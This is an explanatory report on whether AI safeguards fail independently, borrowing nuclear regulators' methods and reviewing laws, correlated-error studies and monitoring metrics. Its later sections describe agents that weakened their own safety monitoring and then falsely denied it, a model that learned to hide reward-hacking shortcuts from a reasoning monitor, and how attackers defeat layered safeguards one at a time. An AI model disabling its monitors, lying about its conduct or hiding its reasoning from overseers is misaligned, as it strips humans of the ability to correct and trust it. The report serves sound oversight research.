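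Four teams finding nothing is encouraging, but weaker evidence than four unrelated searches would be. All four used OpenAI's criteria, and some had tested its models for several launches. A weakness outside those criteria would be missing from every team's results. Long experience helps testers find subtle flaws, so OpenAI has good reason to keep the same teams, but a regulator might want at least one that starts from scratch.

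An evaluator's access can matter as much as its impartiality. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. An outside team without that access might have missed these jailbreaks.

Anthropic lets outside testers examine versions of its model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This is closer to what a study of independence requires, because a tester could compare the versions to find out which failures the refusal training prevents and whether the classifiers would have prevented them anyway.

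### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders made the decision. They relied on an internal report with details that OpenAI does not publish because attackers could use them. That is a good reason to keep the report from the public but a poor one to keep it from a regulator. The NRC regularly reviews material that reactor companies withhold from everyone else.

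Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches a critical level of ability. Google itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When assessing the risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival offers a similar model with few protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

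This reasoning can be correct about the extra harm from one release, but it does not show that the safeguards work. Two companies could each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's release. A regulator should therefore assess how often the safeguards fail before it considers what else is on the market.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk site, describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The same criticism applies to most of the industry. A company may judge its own safeguards honestly and well, but it loses money each week it delays a release.

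### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way.

Signatories to the Code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and use safeguards that hold up against deliberate attacks. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that someone gets around a safeguard. Before releasing a model, each signatory sends a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The Code generally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown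 to be safe and for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

The Code does not explicitly require evidence that safeguards fail independently. But a provider whose safeguards share a weakness needs a larger safety margin, so the AI Office has a good basis for asking for this evidence. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not license models before release, so it can usually reject a claim only after people have started using the model.

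California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both SB 53 and the European Code.

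Under SB 53, no California official can refuse a developer's safety argument, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that called its safeguards statistically independent without evidence might have trouble defending the statement. This may be one reason to prefer a vague word such as "layered", which is very hard to prove false.

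New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in its final form. It requires developers to publish their safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state oversight office. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator could have used that rule to challenge a weak claim about safeguards, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

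At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether federal testers check if safeguards fail together or what evidence would satisfy them.

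The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to block a release. Its guidance on misuse safeguards recommends that developers state what the safeguards must achieve, plan them, gather evidence, arrange to reassess them after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. The guidance does not set a threshold for how independent the safeguards must be from one another.

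The institute also publishes a worked example, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. In it, an imaginary developer hires people to attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and puts that estimate into a model of how much the AI assistant would help somebody cause harm. The developer doesn't have to multiply separate failure rates, because the attackers face all the safeguards at once and any flaw the safeguards share makes their work easier. But the hired attackers may miss a shared flaw that a more patient or skilled attacker would find.

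| Rules or guidance | Evidence of independence between safeguards | Outside evaluators | Power to refuse a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not explicitly required | Usually required under the Code | Yes, mostly after release |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Developers describe how they use them | No, but the state can penalise false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not required | Much as in California | No, but the state can impose penalties |
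| US federal framework | No published requirement | Government testers, by agreement | None in the framework, but export controls have had that effect |
| UK AI Security Institute guidance | No set test | The institute itself, by agreement | No |

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

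The proposals would take some of the final judgement away from the developers. Evaluators inside a company could also see what outsiders cannot, such as whether a monitor and the model it watches come from the same base model. But outside testing and a power to block training don't require anyone to measure how often safeguards fail together, so the law or the regulator would have to require that separately.

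David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a leading developer could favour standards that it already meets and that smaller rivals cannot afford. Reactor companies also tried to shape the NRC's rules, and sometimes their suggestions were good. The NRC could accept those and refuse the others because its own engineers could judge them against a written policy. An AI regulator with neither engineers of its own nor a written policy would probably have to take the developers' word for how independent their safeguards are.

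## How much do the failures of AI safeguards overlap?

A regulator who doubts a developer's claim that its safeguards are independent needs evidence about how often safeguards fail together. Researchers have looked for this evidence by asking what could defeat each safeguard and by measuring how often different AI models make the same mistakes. Google and OpenAI also reported mishaps in October 2026 in which a model and its monitor turned out to depend on each other.

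### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to be safe. They included reinforcement learning from human feedback and the variant in which an AI evaluator gives the feedback. The other five were:

- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
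- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results.
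- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions that might defeat a safety technique and judged which of them would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs so much money or performance that developers don't use it | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
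| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
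| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, and their failures overlap almost completely. Five of the conditions may defeat all three, and collusion may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer who used all three techniques would still be exposed to every condition that threatens human feedback on its own.

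Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore think combining them is promising, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two techniques are compatible.

All 49 entries in Dung and Mai's table are judgements, which they call highly exploratory, and some are shaky. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion in the table, but write in their explanation that it may be prone to both. If the explanation is right, four conditions threaten the technique instead of two. This matters because they recommend it partly on the grounds that few conditions threaten it.

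The entries also don't show how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share five unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and testing, so their comparison covers refusal training but not the classifiers and monitors that developers add to it. A developer could reasonably reply that those are the safeguards most likely to fail under different conditions.

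### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many classifiers and monitors are themselves language models. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, a monitor may miss the cases that the model it monitors gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032.

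Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that each picked one of them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and random wrong answers would match only 12.7% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

Random choice is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. A wrong answer designed to mislead will fool many models for the same reason that it fools many people. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that both choose the right answer would appear to have made the same error.

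Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different difficulty. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a simple count of agreements makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

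Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on each model's confidence in each option and averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

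Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 52% of the questions. If they actually agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as most commercial models are.

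Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. Two teams using different measures reached this conclusion, but their results are not fully independent because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. The models they tested are also far less capable than current ones. If the trend has continued, today's best models share more errors than those did, but new measurements are needed to check this.

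### Does another company's model help?

A developer worried about shared mistakes might buy its monitor from a competitor. Kim and colleagues estimated how much agreement between two models depends on their company, design and accuracy.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
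| Added if the company is the same | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | Not estimated | 8 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 14 points | 5 points |

Using a monitor and a model from different companies reduces shared error only a little. On both leaderboards, models of average accuracy from different companies still agree about 27 percentage points more often than random choice would predict. Judging by HELM, replacing an average monitor and model with more accurate ones would probably add more shared error than changing suppliers would remove. The more accurate pair would still make fewer mistakes in total, so it might be the better choice.

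Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. In 1997, the National Research Council warned against relying on different vendors for independence in nuclear plants, and that warning seems to apply to AI.

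In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well job applicants' CVs matched various jobs. They then simulated 20 employers who each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this is not a rate of shared error. But multiplying the employers' rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants rejected by all of them by a factor of about 60.

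A monitor might be too lenient with models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues tested something close to this by asking nine models to judge whether written answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own. Some of this difference was deserved, because an accurate model is more likely to resemble an accurate judge. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, marks and similarity were still moderately correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

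For example, a large Qwen model made by Alibaba, acting as the judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

These judges were marking exam answers rather than looking for dangerous ones. The overlap could be smaller for monitoring, because a monitor can recognise that somebody is asking for a poison without knowing the right answer to a chemistry question. It could also be larger, because developers may train the model and the monitor on similar examples of harm.

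Two safeguards can also be alike even when they are supposed to work differently. Researchers had proposed adding unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to refusal training. But Łucki and colleagues, cited by Goel and colleagues, found that its effects were similar to those of refusal training. A developer who counted the two as separate layers might be counting much of the same protection twice.

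### From similar mistakes to joint failures

Kim and colleagues measured an agreement rate, which is how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Regulators can't use it to determine how often two safeguards will both fail. A classifier can only block or allow a request, so two classifiers that miss the same harmful request have both allowed it. Their agreement rate would therefore be 100% even if they hardly ever failed together.

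The measure κ is more useful here. If two safeguards each miss a fraction q of harmful requests, we can calculate κ from their decisions on those requests and rearrange the formula:

P(both miss) = q² + κq(1 − q)

The first term is the rate that independence predicts, and the second is the excess. The formula is almost the same as the one that uses the beta factor, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If each safeguard misses 1 request in 100 and κ is 0.1, both miss the same request about 1 time in 920. With a beta factor of 10%, the figure was about 1 in 930.

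A developer could therefore estimate something close to beta by running two safeguards on the same harmful requests and recording every decision. A κ measured on a multiple-choice exam can't replace this test, because the overlap depends on the questions. Two models might share most of their mistakes in law but few in chemistry.

### A ratio for pairs of safeguards

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for two systems that do different jobs. The article is about software security, where models from one family may write a program, defend it and search it for flaws. If one model writes the code and another checks it, Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is

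ρ = P(a flaw gets past both) / [P(the writer makes a flaw) × P(the checker misses an independent flaw)]

An independent flaw is one that testers took from another source and planted. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means the writer and checker tend to fail together, and a lower one means the checker is better at catching this writer's flaws than the planted ones.

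Suppose the writer leaves a flaw in 10% of its programs, and the checker misses 5% of planted flaws but 20% of the writer's flaws. If their failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of programs would contain a flaw that the checker misses. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so ρ is 4. The same calculation works for a chatbot and its monitor if we treat the chatbot's harmful answers as the flaws.

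Ghanem wants testers to report ρ separately for each kind of flaw, since a checker may be independent for some kinds but not others. They should measure it again whenever the developer changes either model. They should also keep the test cases confidential and replace them regularly, because an attacker who knew the cases could prepare for them.

Ghanem also lists six things that two systems can share:

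- training data
- a common base model or design
- a vendor, with its methods of safety training
- tools and instructions
- a method of checking
- the standard they check against

Choosing another vendor deals with the third and perhaps part of the second. A mathematical proof or a conventional program that applies fixed rules can be much more independent of a language model for the flaws it covers. But if the specification permits something harmful, every check against that specification will pass it.

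If the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, the ratio ρ will be above 1 even when the two models have nothing in common. Its maximum also depends on how good the checker is. A checker that misses half of the planted flaws cannot have a ρ above 2, while one that misses 1 in 100 could have a ρ of up to 100. The better checker may therefore have the higher ratio, so a regulator should also ask for the miss rate on the writer's own flaws.

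Getting enough data may be the biggest obstacle. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, testers need about 100,000 requests to collect 100 harmful answers for the monitor to check. Even if the monitor caught all 100, its true miss rate on such answers could be as high as 3%.

Ghanem reports no new experiment. The paper's central hypothesis is that models with shared origins fail together when they build, defend and test software, and Ghanem states that finding ratios of about 1 for such models would refute it. Ghanem also predicts that vendor names will be a poor guide to ρ, which fits what Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

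Ghanem also predicts that human reviewers become less independent if they see the monitor's score before making up their own minds. This is plausible, because people tend to trust automation that is usually right. It is also easy to test, and a simple remedy is to have reviewers record their judgement before they see the score.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The overlap between two safeguards can also change during training. Developers often train models by rewarding successful answers, but a model may discover shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. A developer can penalise the shortcuts it detects and have a monitor read the model's written reasoning, where models often mention what they are doing. The penalty and the monitor look like two separate safeguards.

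In one small training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
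| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed at least 11.2% of them at the start and at least 36.4% by the end, even though the penalty would have seemed to work to anyone who looked only at the reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate, because features that suggest a shortcut do not prove that the model took one.

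Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning could not affect the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. But this result comes from one small run, and earlier research is mixed. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, training made reasoning harder to monitor in some studies but not in others.

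A reliability engineer would call this a common-cause failure. The misdirected penalty left the model taking shortcuts and, because the system applying it could see the model's reasoning, also hid more of them from the monitor. Testing the monitor before training would not have revealed the problem, because it came from how the model changed during training.

Google's response is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026) use this run to explain why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly argues that a model never punished for its reasoning learns that it can think freely there. Developers who follow this rule give up correcting the model through its reasoning so that they can still use the reasoning to check the model.

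Letting monitors read a model's reasoning is probably worth the drawbacks. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that monitors with this access work better than those that see only the model's actions, but they warn that the advantage may not last if training changes or models keep growing. About forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this advantage fragile in July 2025. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to test how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning and to publish the results in system cards.

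Such tests may become available only after a model is released. Cheng points out that a benchmark created after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the model's unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Before then, a developer could have relied on reading that reasoning without knowing how easily the model could alter it.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

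OpenAI described a more direct kind of dependence on 20 October 2026. In two recent cases, its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

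The agents' motive matters a great deal for judging how dangerous they are, but much less for judging whether the monitoring was independent, because they were able to weaken it whatever their reasons. A monitor exists to deal with an agent that misbehaves, so a monitor that the agent can weaken does not meet the IAEA's definition of independent equipment. The fire alarm whose only cable runs through the room it protects does not meet it either.

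This was closer to a cascade than to a common-cause failure, which makes it easier to prevent. OpenAI could run the monitor on computers that the agents cannot access, and require a person to approve any change to it. These measures would not have helped in Google's training run, where the monitor was untouched but the model had stopped writing down the information the monitor relied on.

The false denial also shows why investigators should not rely on an agent's own account of whether its monitoring works. They need records that the agent cannot edit.

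Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially since OpenAI's agents carry out a very large number of tasks. The count may also be too low, because people are less likely to notice an agent's misbehaviour once the agent has weakened the monitoring. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but OpenAI's agents seem to have believed that they had permission, and a test for willingness to break the rules could easily miss a model that has misunderstood them.

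## Where does the comparison between reactors and AI break down?

OpenAI's agents misunderstood an instruction and weakened the equipment that monitors them, which a reactor's pumps cannot do. Such differences matter to a regulator who wants to borrow nuclear methods, because a method may rely on something that is true of reactors but not of AI.

### The published debate

Much of the published debate is about nuclear weapons rather than reactor safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group is close to the work of NRC reviewers.

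Critics have mostly attacked the international proposals, such as OpenAI's suggestion that AI may need an agency like the IAEA. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, explains that IAEA inspections give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI is digital and hard to detect, so inspectors would have no comparable physical material to check. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, object that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the discussion of how to regulate it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the analogy exaggerates how well countries could control the spread of models.

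These are good objections to an IAEA for AI, but most have little bearing on how to review a claim that two safeguards are independent. The exception is the argument from AI Frontiers and several other critics that AI is a general-purpose technology. A reactor protection system has only a few jobs, but nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot's safeguards may have to stop, because a chatbot can help with almost anything.

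*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI, and argues that safety cases can be carried over from one field to the other. But it concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks "can seem unclear" compared with those of nuclear energy. This is a large concession because a safety case has to start from an account of what could go wrong.

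People can support nuclear-style regulation of AI without believing that AI threatens human survival. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes that risk as hypothetical and unproven but still recommends licences and legal duties like those in the nuclear industry.

Hatz defends the comparison even where the two fields differ, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That helps researchers, but a regulator deciding whether to accept a claim also needs to know which steps of the nuclear method still work for AI.

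The nuclear model is also changing. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the push to develop AI is undermining nuclear regulation. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and required the NRC to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. Other critics object instead that nuclear caution costs too much. Whichever side is right, an AI regulator can learn from the NRC's technical criteria, but the criteria will be less useful if the officials applying them are under pressure to grant approval.

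### What nuclear regulators say about AI

Nuclear regulators have had to judge AI because companies want to use it in nuclear plants. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper, which is not formal guidance, sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. In the most demanding cases, no one has time to check the AI's output, so either the AI has to work or more robust equipment has to deal with its failure.

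The three regulators are unwilling to rely on the AI working. They write that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide "any significant assurance". They would rather base the safety argument on what surrounds the AI, such as conventional equipment that limits its inputs and outputs, and several independent layers of protection. They also warn that using the same AI at several reactors could lead to a common-cause failure (CCF) in all of them.

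An AI can weaken a safeguard it has no connection to. For example, if an AI recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often. The reactor's protection system would then have to act more often, which gives it more chances to fail. An AI assistant could similarly overload human reviewers by producing more borderline cases than they can handle.

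Newer work mostly agrees. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British regulator, ONR, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a project that examined two uses of AI to interpret images. It found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing British rules. In some of the cases it considered, other steps in the work would partly make up for the AI's mistakes. Where a failure would be serious, however, research that ONR commissioned has not found a suitable way to show that the AI is safe. ONR sees signs that careful design of the whole system could solve this problem for some applications.

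An international group of regulators, operators and AI specialists considered an AI that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data. They concluded that, for uses with high safety implications, an AI that explains its output is not enough and defence in depth remains essential (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). One option they discussed was checking the AI against fixed rules or a physics model (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

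The American regulator, the NRC, sounds more relaxed. An NRC page last reviewed in November 2026 describes a 2024 assessment that found its regulations and more than 500 guides generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need more guidance. The finding means that the NRC has rules it can apply to AI, but it doesn't show that an AI would meet them. Experience with AI in nuclear power is also limited. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes pilot projects and a small number of deployments, although an IAEA working group on the subject now includes 30 countries.

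Nuclear regulators are therefore most comfortable with AI when something simpler can catch its mistakes. AI developers, by contrast, often use one AI model to check another. An AI regulator can't just forbid this, because no simple device can distinguish a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one. But simpler safeguards exist for some purposes. A developer can check the identity of people who want access to sensitive abilities, or run an agent on a computer with no route to the internet. The nuclear regulators' objection is about the evidence for an AI's reliability, and although AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, a more capable model doesn't automatically come with better evidence.

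### Attackers instead of accidents

In a reactor, an unusual combination of conditions may trigger a hidden software defect, but nobody is usually trying to produce that combination. People do search for requests that defeat AI safeguards, and they can reuse and share the ones they find.

Revision 9 of the NRC's guidance mostly leaves protection against attackers to other rules. If an application describes cybersecurity features, NRC staff check only that they would not interfere with the safety system. The staff also expect the safety system to have no electronic path that outsiders could use to get in, and they cite a device that lets data flow in only one direction as an acceptable solution. Such a device wouldn't work for a public chatbot, which has to accept messages from strangers.

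Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can understate the risk from an attacker, even when the safeguards are statistically independent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 attempts gets past each safeguard. An attacker who must get past both at once by luck would need about a million attempts on average. But if the attacker can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt, they may be able to work on one at a time, taking about 1,000 attempts to find a trick for the first and another 1,000 for the second. If the tricks still work when combined, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts instead of a million.

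A coping analysis starts after the software has failed, so for the first safeguard it makes no difference whether an attacker or an accident caused the failure. But Preckshot's method then assumes that all the other equipment works. An attacker who has defeated one safeguard will move on to the next, so the regulator needs to know how the backup performs against people who already have a way past the first.

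The NRC's risk-informed approach is harder to apply to AI. It requires an estimate of how often events that could start an accident occur, and engineers have decades of data on broken pipes and turbine shutdowns. Attacks on a chatbot have no stable rate, because thousands of people may try a new jailbreak the day somebody publishes it.

The model may also defeat a safeguard. A reactor protection system compares a temperature with a fixed limit, but an agent's monitor has to judge whether a series of actions is leading to danger. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone can identify every sequence of actions a fully autonomous AI could take, so a monitor can only react once the situation has become unsafe. The monitor may also mistake an unusual but sensible plan for a failure.

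Adelard's answer is to limit what the AI can affect, for example by keeping an autonomous robot in an enclosed space. The walls protect people whatever the robot's software does. The equivalent for an agent that works on computers is a set of permissions it cannot change. A regulator can check those permissions more easily than it can check the monitor's judgement. However, tight permissions make the agent less useful.

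### No agreed accidents and no dose limit

AI regulators have no agreed list of accidents or limits to use in a coping analysis. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that many nuclear rules grew out of accidents such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI has no comparable history, so it might seem too early to write such a list.

The history of protection software suggests that regulators can act before an accident, because the NRC adopted its 1993 policy without waiting for one. Limits are also partly a matter of choice. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues this about the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. Critics say that AI lacks such a line, but countries had to negotiate the nuclear one and often disagreed about where it was.

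An AI regulator could also begin with a provisional list. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad requirements, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and giving the regulator a lot of oversight and discretion. More specific rules would follow gradually.

Engineers can use physics to calculate the radiation dose at a plant's boundary after a pipe breaks, and a regulator can compare that dose with a limit. They have no similar way to calculate how many people will die because a chatbot gave one dangerous answer, since that depends on who receives it and what they do next. The regulator may therefore have to set a requirement for something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as the minimum amount of work skilled testers must do to get dangerous help. A developer could meet this requirement and still cause serious harm if the testers were looking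 for the wrong kind of help.

### Safe states and released weights

Shutting down a reactor puts it in a fairly safe state, although the fuel still needs cooling for a long time afterward. An AI service that runs on the developer's own computers can have a safe state too. If a classifier fails, the service can refuse all requests on the subjects that classifier covers. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition lock that designers adjust so that its mistakes tend to keep people out.

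A model whose weights the developer has published has no such state. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run it without the classifiers, the monitor or the account bans. Further training may also remove the model's refusals.

Nobody can recall radioactive material after a major release, or a model's weights after publication. Regulators still license reactors, but a reactor has a containment building to hold the material in if everything else fails, whereas a developer who publishes weights deliberately gives up the safeguards outside the model. A regulator should therefore give those safeguards no credit when deciding about publication, and has to decide before the weights are published.

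Theft of a private model's weights is a common cause of failure because it defeats every external safeguard at once. If thieves have a 1 in 100 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, adding classifiers cannot reduce that year's chance of an unprotected copy below 1 in 100.

### Safeguards that keep changing

Plant owners rarely change protection software, so a review that takes more than three years, as Limerick's did, can still be worth doing. If an AI service has four safeguards and the developer updates each one every month, the combination changes 48 times a year, or 144 times during a three-year review. In their joint paper, the three nuclear regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow and methodical approach.

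The size of each change matters as well as the number. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects only one part of a program. Adelard explains that retraining an AI changes its behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict, even in areas that seem unrelated to the change. Retraining may correct some errors and introduce others. Two safeguards that rarely failed together may therefore do so more often after one is updated, even if that one now scores better.

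The evidence can also go out of date even when the developer changes nothing. An AI component usually works best on the kinds of input that were common in its training, so its failure rate depends on what people send it, and attackers keep changing their methods.

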